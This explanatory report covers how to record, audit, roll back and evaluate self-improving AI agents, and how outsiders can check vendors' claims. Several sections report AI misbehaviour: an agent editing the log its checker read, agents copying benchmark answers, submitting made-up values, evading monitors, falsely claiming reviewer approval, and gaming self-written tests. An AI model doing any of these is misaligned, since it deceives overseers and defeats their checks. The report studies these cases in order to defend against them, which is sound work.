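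## What must an agent system record to be inspectable?

Suppose an analyst works out the manager's average wholesale price by hand and gets $3,100, so she knows the agent's answer of $31 was wrong. To find out how the agent reached that answer, she needs to know what input the model received, what the agent did, which version was running, what permissions it had, and which notes or skills could have influenced the answer. The company can tell her only if it was already recording this information when the manager asked the agent.

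### Nested, timed spans

Engineers already have a way to record work that passes through many programs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for monitoring software. Its *Traces* explains that a trace consists of spans, each describing one unit of work. A span has a name, a start time, an end time, any number of labelled details, and the ID of its parent, the larger piece of work it belongs to. All the spans in a trace share one trace ID, so a program can reassemble them into a tree.

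With OpenTelemetry's names for an agent's operations, the manager's session could look like this:

```
invoke_agent                     0.0–6.1 s
    search_memory                0.0–0.1 s
    chat (requests a query)      0.1–2.4 s
    execute_tool (runs it)       2.4–3.0 s
    chat (writes the reply)      3.0–6.1 s
```

Spans can also link to spans in other traces. OpenTelemetry provides these links for cases where one request queues a job that runs later. A note that one session writes and another session reads fits the same pattern.

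Several coding agents already produce such data. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a similar tree from Copilot in the VS Code editor. Codex and Claude Code both export logs and measurements, and Claude Code also exports traces in beta. A company that builds its own agent may have to add spans for its own tools by hand.

### Which fields the record needs

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give recorded details standard names, so that one company's software can interpret another's records. The conventions are unfinished, so field names may still change. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, leaving only a notice of the move in *Generative AI semantic conventions*. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that on August 21 the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release.

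The table compares what an investigator needs with the conventions. It uses the field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* as it stood at the time of the move, except for the memory operations, which are newer.

| Question | What to record | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model see? | The exact context of every model call | Fields exist, off by default |
| What did the agent do? | Every model output, tool input and tool result | Fields exist, content off by default |
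| Which version was running? | Model, scaffold and prompt versions, sampling settings | Fields for most of these |
| What was it allowed to do? | The user, the agent's permissions, any approvals | No field for permissions |
| What had it learned? | Every memory read and write, with provenance | Memory operations and their content |
| Who judged the result? | The evaluator, its version and its score | Score and explanation, no version |

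OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises developers of monitoring software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. With the default settings, the company's trace would contain the model's name, the duration of each step and the number of tokens, but not the note, the number 3100 or the answer.

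Version fields can be misleading too. An agent may request a model by a general name, such as "gpt-4", and get a reply from a specific version, such as "gpt-4-0613", so the record should include both. For the agent itself, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires a version only if the application provides one. This works when developers release each new version, but an agent that rewrites its own skills can change without getting a new version number. Developers could solve this by computing the version automatically from the current text of the prompts, skills and code.

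### From the wrong answer to the kettle session

Here is a shortened record of the two sessions. The last column lists the earlier entries that each entry drew on.

| Entry | Session | What happened | Content | Drew on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Kettle, June 2 | Query returned a result | Average price in online orders: 4250 | |
| 42 | Kettle, June 2 | Agent read a table description | Online orders: price in cents | |
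| 43 | Kettle, June 2 | Agent wrote note 7, version 1 | "prices are stored in cents" | 41, 42 |
| 88 | Manager, June 9 | Session began | Manager's account, read-only access, model and scaffold versions, temperature 1 | |
| 89 | Manager, June 9 | Scaffold loaded note 7, version 1 | "prices are stored in cents" | 43 |
| 90 | Manager, June 9 | Query returned a result | Average price in wholesale invoices: 3100 | |
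| 91 | Manager, June 9 | Agent replied | "$31" | 88, 89, 90 |
| 92 | Manager, June 9 | Checker, version 4, graded the reply | Pass | 91 |

The analyst starts at entry 91, the wrong reply. The query result in entry 90 is correct, so she turns to the note in entry 89, which leads to entry 43 in the kettle session. From there she goes to entry 42 and sees that the description covered only online orders. Entry 92 shows that version 4 of the checker also missed the error, so she should recheck other answers that version passed.

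She can also search forwards from entry 43 for every session that loaded note 7, since the note may have made other answers wrong. Some products support both kinds of search. Latitude's *Memory* describes a monitoring service that keeps every version of a memory, links each change to the session that made it, and lists each time an agent retrieved the memory. If the agent's developers leave out the text of a memory, Latitude can record only that something changed.

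The record gives the analyst the exact context she needs to run the model with and without the note, but it can't show that the note caused the division.

The last column is hard to fill in well. The scaffold can automatically list everything in the context when the agent writes a note, but after a long session that could be hundreds of entries. The agent could instead cite the entries it relied on. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that such citations may cover only part of the evidence, so a well-supported note can look unsupported. If the system kept both, an investigator could start with the citations and fall back on the full list.

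The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing each memory with its source, time, author, supporting evidence, update history and a record of how the agent transformed the evidence. It also recommends distinguishing what an agent observed from what it inferred. Entry 42 is an observation about one table and entry 43 is an inference about all prices, so labeling entry 43 as an inference might have warned a reviewer. When a background review merges several notes, the new note has to point to all the old ones. *MemLineage* (2026) does this by storing a list of parent entries with each memory.

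A note can have perfect provenance and still be false. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a genuine booking confirmation, which remains traceable after someone cancels the booking. Note 7 would likewise remain traceable after a switch to dollars made it false.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent with a command line may be able to edit its own log if the log is an ordinary file on the same machine. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, one version got a perfect score by changing the log that its checker read. The company can prevent this by having a separate service store the log under an account the agent can't use, and by letting the scaffold add entries but not change or delete them.

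A gateway, a program that passes requests between the agent and the model provider, can record every call that goes through it. But as Wang points out, it doesn't record tools that run locally or model calls that take another route.

An administrator could still alter the stored record. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string, the hash. Changing even one letter of the text changes the hash, and the function is designed so that nobody can feasibly find another text with the same one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the common hash function SHA-256 in these steps:

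1. The logging program combines the first entry with a fixed starting value and stores the hash of the result.
2. It combines each later entry $e_i$ with the hash before it, and stores $h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$, where $\|$ means joining the two texts.
3. To check the log, a verifier recomputes every hash from the start and reports the first one that doesn't match.

Suppose someone rewrites entry 43 so that the note names the online orders table, which would make the later mistake look like the model's fault. The stored hash of entry 43 no longer matches its contents. If they replace that hash, entry 44 fails the check because its hash was computed partly from the old one. Replacing entry 44's hash makes entry 45 fail, and so on to the end of the log.

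Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate all the hashes, or delete the log and start a new one. Cutting off the most recent entries also leaves a valid, shorter chain. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a security system for robots controlled by language models. The system therefore periodically signs the latest hash or deposits it with a separate trusted service. If it deposits a hash once a day, somebody could remove up to a day's entries without being detected immediately.

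*VCT* (2026) describes another way to protect the entries, an older scheme by Schneier and Kelsey in which the secret key that authenticates entries keeps changing. An intruder who takes over the machine gets only the current key and can't forge earlier entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) stores hashes on a blockchain and mentions a draft internet standard for agents' audit logs that uses hash chaining.

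If the chain agrees with a deposited hash, nobody has altered, removed or reordered the earlier entries since the deposit. The entries can still be false or incomplete. If the scaffold had recorded 3010 instead of 3100, the chain would preserve the wrong number. If the scaffold had never recorded a query, the chain would have no gap, because the next entry would follow the previous one. The company could find the missing query by comparing the record with the database's log, if a different system keeps that log.

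### Cost, privacy and deletion

Recording every context takes more storage than one might expect, because scaffolds such as Codex send the whole conversation with each call. If a run has 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the contexts contain

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 5.05 \text{ million tokens}$$

in total, although the run has only 100,000 tokens of distinct text. The scaffold can avoid most of this by saving each piece of text once and recording, for each call, which pieces the context contained and in what order.

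When content in live systems is large or sensitive, OpenTelemetry recommends storing it elsewhere and keeping only references in the spans. The company could then let its engineers see how long each query took while restricting access to customers' names in the results.

Deleting personal data would break a hash chain that covers the data directly. The company can avoid this by putting only a hash of the data into the chain. It can then delete the data and still verify everything else. It should add a long random value to the data before hashing, and delete that value along with the data. Otherwise anyone with the hash could recover a short item, such as a price, by hashing every plausible value until one matched.

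OpenTelemetry lets each operator decide how long to keep data. Deleting traces after 30 days might be reasonable for ordinary software, but an agent can use a note for years. If somebody discovered an error in August, the traces of both June sessions would be gone, and note 7 would point to a deleted session. A better rule is to keep the evidence behind a note for as long as the note, or anything derived from it, remains in use. For note 7, the operator would keep the table description, which contains no personal data, and could delete the rest of the session.

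If the provider withholds the model's full reasoning, as OpenAI does with Codex, the company can store only the summary and the encrypted block. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of reasoning tokens, so the analyst might learn that the model wrote 2,000 tokens before answering "$31" but be unable to read them. Outside evaluators sometimes see more. For example, METR analysed reasoning traces from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it assessed that model's risks.

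### Playing back a run and running it again

Developers use "replay" for two procedures. One, playback, runs the scaffold's code again but gives it the recorded model outputs and tool results instead of making new calls. The agent takes the same steps each time, and nothing touches the database. Playback costs little to run and helps developers find bugs in the scaffold. For instance, if the scaffold had dropped a table description while assembling the context, it would drop it again during playback, and a developer could pause the program at that point.

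Playback can't show what the agent would have done without the note, because the recorded reply came from an input that included it. The developer has to remove the note and run the model again, but the model may reply differently even when the input is unchanged. OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result". If the provider has withdrawn that version of the model, she can't rerun it at all, however good the record is.

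A demonstration in which an agent repeats its failure exactly may therefore be playback of a recording. That would show that the recording is detailed enough to drive the scaffold, but it would not show how often the model makes the mistake.

### Reading thousands of traces

The analyst began with an answer she knew was wrong, but finding problems that nobody has reported requires far more reading. A single trace can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Its tool Docent uses language models to search traces for runs that show a behaviour the user describes.

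Docent has found problems that scores alone did not reveal. On the InterCode benchmark, it showed that agents were trying to use software packages missing from the test environment. When the researchers added the packages, GPT-4o's score rose from 68.6% to 78%, which is good evidence that the diagnosis was right.

In another case, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a careers page that features Transluce's work, reports that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one. Transluce attributes the lower score to these time-outs. That is plausible, but some of those runs might have failed anyway, so confirming it would require rerunning both models with a longer limit.

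The largest published use of Docent on benchmark runs may be the one for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that tests many agents under the same conditions. Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, reports that it covered 2,184 of 25,000 runs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 came across the benchmark's own page in a web search and took the answer from it. In another, DeepSeek V3 couldn't open a file it needed to reproduce a paper's results, so it submitted a made-up fixed value. The analysis also showed that an agent in the official code of TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, had real test questions among the examples in its prompt. The researchers discovered this only after they had finished testing the agent, and removed its results.

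Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions. It reports severe cases of agents evading monitors in about 2% of sessions and of agents misrepresenting their success in about another 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

These figures depend on how often the reading model is wrong. The leaderboard's researchers checked a sample of the runs that Docent had flagged, which measures false alarms but not missed cases. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that the agency had too many transcripts for people to read them all. CAISI staff confirmed every case of cheating that the agency reported, but NIST, its parent agency, acknowledges that the review tool may have missed others.

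Measuring missed cases takes much more reading. If 2% of sessions contain a certain behaviour and the tool finds half of them, about 1% of the unflagged sessions also contain it. A person would have to read about 300 unflagged sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for this kind of analysis but considers the objection that a model reading long traces can fail in the same ways as the agents it evaluates. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) gives the objection some support. The study had three models judge whether eight configurations of the coding agent OpenHands had fixed software issues, then compared their verdicts with test results. GPT-6 Sol, the judge with the lowest range of false approval rates, wrongly accepted between 9.4% and 57.6% of failed attempts, depending on the configuration.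 For a Gemini model, the range was 23.0% to 81.8%. The judges' error rates still differed between configurations when the study compared the configurations on the same issues.

These judges were not using Docent, and deciding whether code works is harder than spotting a copied answer. But a self-improving agent is also a series of different configurations. If a monitoring tool flags fewer of its sessions in June than in March, the agent may be behaving better, or the tool may be missing more. To tell which, the company would need people to check samples of flagged and unflagged sessions from both months.

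## Which designs make a learning agent easier to check?

A record lets the company trace an answer it already knows is wrong. To catch errors earlier, the company has to test the agent, and some designs are much easier to test than others.

### Parts that can be tested alone

Suppose the company rebuilds its database agent as three modules. One chooses a table, one queries it, and one converts the result to dollars. Each module declares its inputs and outputs. The converter, for example, takes a number and the name of the table it came from, and returns an amount in dollars.

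A developer can now test the converter without running the rest of the agent. She gives it 4250 from online orders and 3100 from wholesale invoices, and checks that it returns $42.50 and $3,100. The declared inputs also guard against the original mistake, because the converter requires the table's name, which the agent left out of its note.

This works only if the converter is ordinary code, because a skill written as text does nothing until a model reads it (*Authoring Agent Skills*, 2026).

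Some skill libraries require each skill to pass its own tests before it is added. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) describes a system in which each scientific skill has a contract listing the arguments and files it accepts. Before adding a skill, the system checks that it runs as the contract says. If live resources are too expensive or unstable for testing, the system uses made-up data and checks that the outputs are stable. These checks are a minimum standard, and some tests fall below it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) warns that passing automatically generated tests may show only that a function doesn't immediately crash.

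Dividing a scaffold into parts can also help show whether anyone understands a change to it. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a coding agent with four versioned parts: its system prompt, its tools, its saved lessons, and "hooks" that give guidance at certain points in a task. The model that proposes an edit must predict which tasks will improve and which will get worse, and the next round tests the prediction. If the score rises but the prediction was wrong, the developers know the edit worked for a reason other than the one the model expected.

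Modules that pass their own tests can still fail together. For example, if someone changes the query module to return dollars instead of cents, the converter will still divide by a hundred and produce the wrong amount.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports a severe case of this problem. The researchers taught small models individual skills, storing each as a short block of learned numbers placed before the input. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328. When a model had to apply two skills in a single call, average accuracy was at most 7.6% in each of the seven combinations of model and task. When it applied the first skill, wrote out the result and applied the second skill in another call, accuracy was 88.2% to 100%. For the digit tasks, two calls took about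 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as one.

The researchers then trained skills alongside particular partners until the typical pair worked at least 95% of the time in one call. When they replaced each partner with another block that did the same operation and scored at least 90% alone, typical accuracy fell to 12.7% on one model and 0.5% on the other. A developer who tested each replacement only on its own would have approved it.

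Agents that save text or code may have less trouble combining skills. On the largest model in one set of tests, a single call with written instructions did about as well as two calls for 16 of 18 pairs of skills that edited different parts of a record. Any agent should still write out the intermediate result, because this also lets a checker see which step went wrong.

### Memory that can be rolled back

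A company can compare or restore an agent's old notes only if it kept them. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude replace text in a memory file or delete the file, but leaves storage to the developer, so a deleted note is lost unless the developer kept a copy. Anthropic's managed memory service lets developers restore an earlier version.

Dreaming could make this problem worse because it rewrites a whole memory at once. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the feature avoids this by writing a separate new memory, based on the existing one and up to 100 past sessions, and leaving the old one unchanged. A developer can compare the two, adopt or discard the new one, and read the transcript of the revision afterwards. If dreaming had changed "prices are stored in cents" to "all prices are in cents", the comparison would show the new wording, but the reviewer would still have to know that it was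 wrong.

In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) describe a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's whole memory at every write. They tested it by having agents take in a long conversation and then answer questions as if the conversation had stopped earlier. Agents using Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.1% with a restored snapshot, compared with 2.3% when their memory was left unchanged and the model was told to ignore later information.

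ChronoMem users can ask for a rollback in ordinary language, such as "undo the update about the Paris trip". But in a test, the system's first choice was the right version only 20.5% of the time, so it is safer to pick a version by its number. A rollback also removes all later versions from the history, so an investigator would want to copy those first.

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, tested whether a rollback restores an agent's behaviour. When they ran an unchanged airline customer service agent twice, 95% of the test tasks had the same outcome both times. When they edited the agent's prompt and then restored the saved original, outcomes also matched on 95% of tasks. They then hid the original and had a model write a prompt to undo the edit. Its three attempts matched the original agent's outcomes on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for an unchanged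 agent on the same tasks. Saving a copy is therefore much safer than relying on an agent to reverse its own changes.

Even a perfect rollback can't take back answers employees have already used. Wang and Qi tried three prompt changes that passed their automatic check. Each altered the outcome of 24% to 28% of tasks, compared with 8% with no change. In total, 18 outcomes improved and 20 got worse, so the average score hardly changed.

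The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that some systems can undo changes to individual parts of their scaffold, but that guarantees covering the whole system are not yet standard.

### Separating the proposer from the evaluator

An agent that writes its own tests can pass them without getting better. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote programs to play five Atari games, along with the tests for those programs. After ten rounds, all 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, but 15 of them played worse than a program that moved at random. GPT-5.5's programs got perfect scores on its own tests in all five games, including Pong, where its program lost by the maximum 21 points.

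Guo and colleagues then added an outside check called SEAL, which compares each new program with the current one on hidden games. The agent receives only the decision to accept or reject the new program. If the new program is clearly worse, SEAL restores both the old program and the old tests.

When every method got the same number of proposals in the game Breakout, four models reached an average final score of 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A simpler method, which used the agent's own tests but restored the old version after a failure, reached 13.9, so most of the gain in this comparison came from keeping old versions. SEAL beat the simpler method by more in a larger experiment, but the methods in that experiment didn't all get the same number of proposals.

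Five of six models did worse when the agents were told their scores on the hidden games, and the sixth did not improve, possibly because the agents adapted to those games. Accept-or-reject answers still reveal some information, though less than scores do. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that using one hidden test for many proposals requires a separate argument that the test is still valid. In one of Guo and colleagues' runs, SEAL accepted a program whose score on the hidden games had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, while its score in the final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

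Commercial products are starting to separate doing the work from judging it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a feature in which a developer writes down what a successful result looks like and a separate grader, with its own context, judges the agent's output. This stops the agent from changing the definition of success, but the grader can still be wrong.

The platform at Wang and Qi's company used a language model to score sets of training examples. The model was supposed to give a lower score when a few tasks dominated a set, but Wang and Qi found that in one configuration it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the set was. Nobody had noticed, because the evaluator always returned a score and never reported an error. Wang and Qi recommend testing an evaluator by deleting the information it is supposed to judge and checking that its score changes.

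Wang and Qi also recommend comparing an evaluator's verdicts with those of a trusted reference. Accuracy can be a misleading measure of agreement, because an evaluator that approves everything is 90% accurate if 90 of 100 proposed changes are good. They therefore use a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for an evaluator that always gives the same verdict.

On Wang and Qi's platform, a change can go live without a person's approval only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured the evaluator. Edits to prompts, tools and skills can qualify, but changes to the model's weights always need a person's approval. So far, they have tested the reasoning behind this rule only on prompt edits.

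### AgentDevel: treating changes as software releases

Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, combines several of these ideas. When programmers release a new version of ordinary software, they rerun the old tests to make sure that everything still works. AgentDevel, published in January 2026, does the same for an agent:

1. The system runs the current agent on a fixed set of development tasks and saves the traces.
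2. Ordinary tests score the results where such tests exist. A separate model, the critic, reads the traces and describes each failure, such as a missing step or an invalid tool argument. The critic can't see the agent's prompt or code, and it doesn't suggest causes or repairs.
3. The system writes and runs scripts that count the types of failure and look for patterns in the traces.
4. It produces one release candidate, which may change the prompt, the code or the tools, and states which failures the candidate should fix.
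5. It runs the candidate on the same tasks and lists every task that changed from fail to pass or from pass to fail.
6. It either promotes the candidate to be the new official version or discards it.

A separate set of test tasks stays unused until the end. The system also saves each script, edit and list of changed tasks, so a person can see why it accepted or rejected a candidate.

Suppose the company uses this procedure with its hundred questions. The current agent answers 60 correctly, and a candidate with a new instruction to convert prices from cents answers 67.

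| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Current agent right** | 55 | 5 |
| **Current agent wrong** | 12 | 28 |

The average has risen by seven points, but the agent now gets five questions wrong that it used to get right. If all five are about wholesale invoices, the company can reject the candidate and try one that limits the instruction to online orders. That version might keep the 12 fixes without the five new errors and score 72.

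The five failures could also be bad luck, so the company should ask those questions several more times with both versions before blaming the new instruction.

Changes that help an agent solve new tasks usually also make it fail some that it used to solve. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four methods to improve agents' scaffolds, each with two starting scaffolds and two benchmarks. They ran the resulting 16 agents eight times on every task. Each agent solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved, but failed all eight attempts at others that the original had solved at least once. One agent's average score rose by 5.2 points even though it lost ten tasks this way. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, since an agent that solves a task one time in eight will fail eight attempts in a row about a third of the time.

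Zhang tested AgentDevel with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of tasks solved rose from 15% to 30% on SWE-bench Verified and from 17% to 35.5% on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, the score rose from 54% to 73.5%.

In the StableToolBench log, the third candidate fixed 42 tasks, more than any other candidate, but broke 28. AgentDevel's release check rejected it, although a check based only on the total number of tasks solved would have accepted it. The eight accepted candidates together fixed 142 tasks and broke 25.

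Zhang also removed parts of the procedure one at a time and ran each version on WebArena.

| Version | Test tasks solved | Development tasks solved | Tasks fixed | Tasks broken | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AgentDevel | 34.2% | 78.5% | 214 | 18 | 3.1% |
| No release check | 35.0% | 81.0% | 230 | 95 | 14.8% |
| No diagnostic scripts | 31.8% | 74.0% | 150 | 22 | 3.9% |
| Critic sees prompt and code | 32.5% | 83.5% | 205 | 40 | 6.7% |

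Far fewer tasks broke along the way with the release check, though the final score was slightly higher without it. Letting the critic see the agent's prompt and code improved results on the development tasks but lowered them on the test tasks, possibly because the changes had become too specific to the development tasks.

The full system may have the same problem, since it solved 78.5% of the development tasks but only 34.2% of the test tasks. Zhang counted regressions only on the development tasks, so the 3.1% doesn't show how often the changes broke anything else. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes this as a general limit of such checks, which measure regressions only on the tasks they run.

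On StableToolBench, each of Zhang's accepted candidates broke at most 0.7% of the tasks that the agent had been passing. That is surprisingly low, given that 8% of outcomes changed in Wang and Qi's experiment even though the agent hadn't changed. StableToolBench is designed to give reproducible results, which may explain the difference. Zhang could have tested this by running the unchanged agent twice to measure chance variation, but doesn't report doing so.

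Better tests catch more regressions, though not all of them. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), tests designed to detect changes in the behaviour of a coding agent, mini-swe-agent, rejected 59.9% of the edits that changed its behaviour and wrongly rejected 4.0% of those that didn't. The project's ordinary tests rejected only 25.3% of the edits that changed its behaviour. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if an agent can be any program, no checking procedure that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Such guarantees are possible only when developers restrict what they check, for example to performance on a fixed set of tasks.

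### Whether people find modular agents easier to debug

There is little direct evidence on which designs make a learning agent easier to check. No published experiment seems to have had people look for the same faults in a modular agent and an equally capable non-modular one. In 2025, Epperson and colleagues wrote that there was little research even on how developers use debugging tools for multi-agent systems.

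The closest evidence may be Hutter and Pradel's study, in which twelve people found bugs more often with an interactive debugger than with ordinary logs. But that study compared ways of examining an agent, not ways of building one. Zhang measured how AgentDevel's agents performed, not whether a human auditor could follow AgentDevel's records.

For now, the case for modular agents rests mostly on experience with ordinary software and on the fact that developers can test the parts automatically. The comparison is imperfect. As *Authoring Agent Skills* notes, programmers have tools that catch many badly connected parts before a program runs. No comparable tool checks whether two skills written in English fit together.

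### What the structure costs

Dividing an agent into modules helps a developer locate a fault, even if, as critics can object, each module is still opaque. If a language model chooses the wholesale invoices table by mistake, she can see that it chose the wrong table, and she can give that module a hundred more questions and count its errors. She still can't see why it chose that table.

Structure can also make an agent less capable. The company's three modules can't compare online prices with wholesale prices, because the first module names only one table. An agent without modules could run two queries. Earlier results also showed that agents that kept their full history often outperformed agents with dedicated memory systems, and that detailed rules about what to save could limit stronger models.

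A company can constrain how an agent's changes get approved instead of how the agent works. AgentDevel lets a candidate alter any part of the prompt, code or tools, provided the result passes the release check. Similarly, the company could let its agent write notes in any form, while keeping every old version and storing the test answers where the agent can't reach them.

Keeping old versions of an agent's memory may not make the agent less accurate. In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026) stored an agent's reasoning and memory in git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, and compared it with three other kinds of memory and with no memory. Git didn't help the agent find relevant memories, but it didn't reduce accuracy either, and it added a full history and a way to merge two agents' memories.

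Approval rules have costs of their own, especially strict ones. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system in which language models propose edits and fixed checks decide which to keep. One check rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent had already solved. Suppose an agent has solved 60 tasks and has a 98% chance of solving each one again. The chance that it solves all 60 on the next run is

$$0.98^{60} \approx 30\%,$$

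so if each task gets one attempt, this rule would reject about 70% of completely harmless edits.

Even a correct rejection can discard something useful. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that stricter rules sometimes threw out versions worth keeping. They also tried to improve each agent in four groups of existing agents, and the highest-scoring agent did not improve the most on average in any group.

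When an edit helps some tasks and harms others, HarnessX can keep it by creating a second version of the agent and sending each task to the version that suits it. The company would then have to check several agents and the component that chooses between them. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker versions in an archive as starting points for later ones, which suggests a simpler arrangement. The company could store rejected candidates for further development while its employees keep using the last approved version.

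## What can outsiders verify about a company's claims?

The company with the sales database can test its own agent because it has the old notes, the traces and the right answers. Suppose it considers replacing that agent with one that a vendor advertises as learning from use. How much of that claim it can check depends on what the vendor lets it see.

| What an outsider has | What they can test | What they still can't tell |
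|---|---|---|
| Published scores | Whether the vendor compared the right things | Whether the scores are accurate |
| The product itself | Whether the agent does better with its learned state than without it | Why it does better, or what the vendor changed in the meantime |
| Full traces | Whether the agent used what it had learned, or gamed a test | Whether the vendor handed over every trace |
| Internal data and staff | How fast unreleased versions improve, and what the vendor's own tests found | Anything the vendor never measured |

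Published scores can show that a claim lacks support, but rarely that it is false. If a vendor reports a rising score and mentions no stateless baseline, outsiders know only that the vendor hasn't published the comparison needed to support its claim. Outsiders with access to the product can run that comparison themselves.

### A product advertised as learning from use

Nous Research's page for Hermes Agent gives no measurement to back its claim that the agent improves with use. A customer can test the claim without help from Nous Research. They would need to run two copies of the agent on the same tasks, one with its notes and skills and one without, and repeat the tasks enough times to tell a gain from noise.

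Lenton and colleagues ran a check of this kind with their grid puzzles, and Hermes's skills made no difference under the default instructions. This was a single test with one model on an unusual kind of task. Hermes might still improve for someone who uses it on the same databases for months, though nobody seems to have published a test of that.

Agent developers generally publish little about their testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which describes 30 agents as of the end of 2025, found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. These figures are about safety, not learning, and some developers may have published more since. A buyer will probably still have to do most of the testing.

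### Logs the law will require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will soon require makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to build in automatic logging of events throughout the systems' lifetimes. The logs are meant to let people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the systems work in use. Makers and users will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

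These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), covers the amendment that postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that answers questions about kettle prices would probably not count as high-risk.

An event log alone would not be enough to test a claim of learning. Suppose a hiring agent keeps notes on which applicants managers liked, and its maker says the notes have improved its choices. The log might show that the agent loaded a note and then rejected an applicant. To find out whether the note helped, someone would have to rerun the agent without it and know which decision was right.

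The log may not contain enough for that rerun. Article 12 describes the purposes of logging but sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A maker could therefore log each decision without storing the exact context or the origin of a note. Changes that a maker planned and documented in its original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, which may exclude much ordinary note-taking from that category. Authorities can demand to see the logs, but the Act gives outside researchers no such right.

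### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some claims of improvement are about a whole laboratory. AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones, and outsiders want to know how much this speeds up progress.

Outsiders can check some of a company's claims by testing its released models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. But such tests don't cover models a company hasn't released, and they can't show what caused the progress.

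METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much deeper access. It examines people and AI systems improving models together, rather than an agent editing itself. Between August 12 and October 29, METR devoted the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff to the project and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

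*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not try the unreleased models itself. METR had asked only for records and interviews. So even this level of access did not include using the models, which any customer can do with a released product.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The published part of the evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared its growth in two periods:

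$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points per year since October 2025}}{\text{points per year before}} \approx 1.9.$$

The index is estimated to be rising 1.9 times as fast as it used to. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well.

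The estimate is a ratio, so it depends on the earlier rate of progress as much as the later one. Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, just as an unlucky baseline run inflates an agent's gain. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

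The internal data helped most in showing whether progress had sped up or only jumped once, which outsiders couldn't tell from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the unreleased models continue the faster trend, which makes it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old rate. To put the unreleased models on the same timeline as the released ones, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees got access to each one.

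### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

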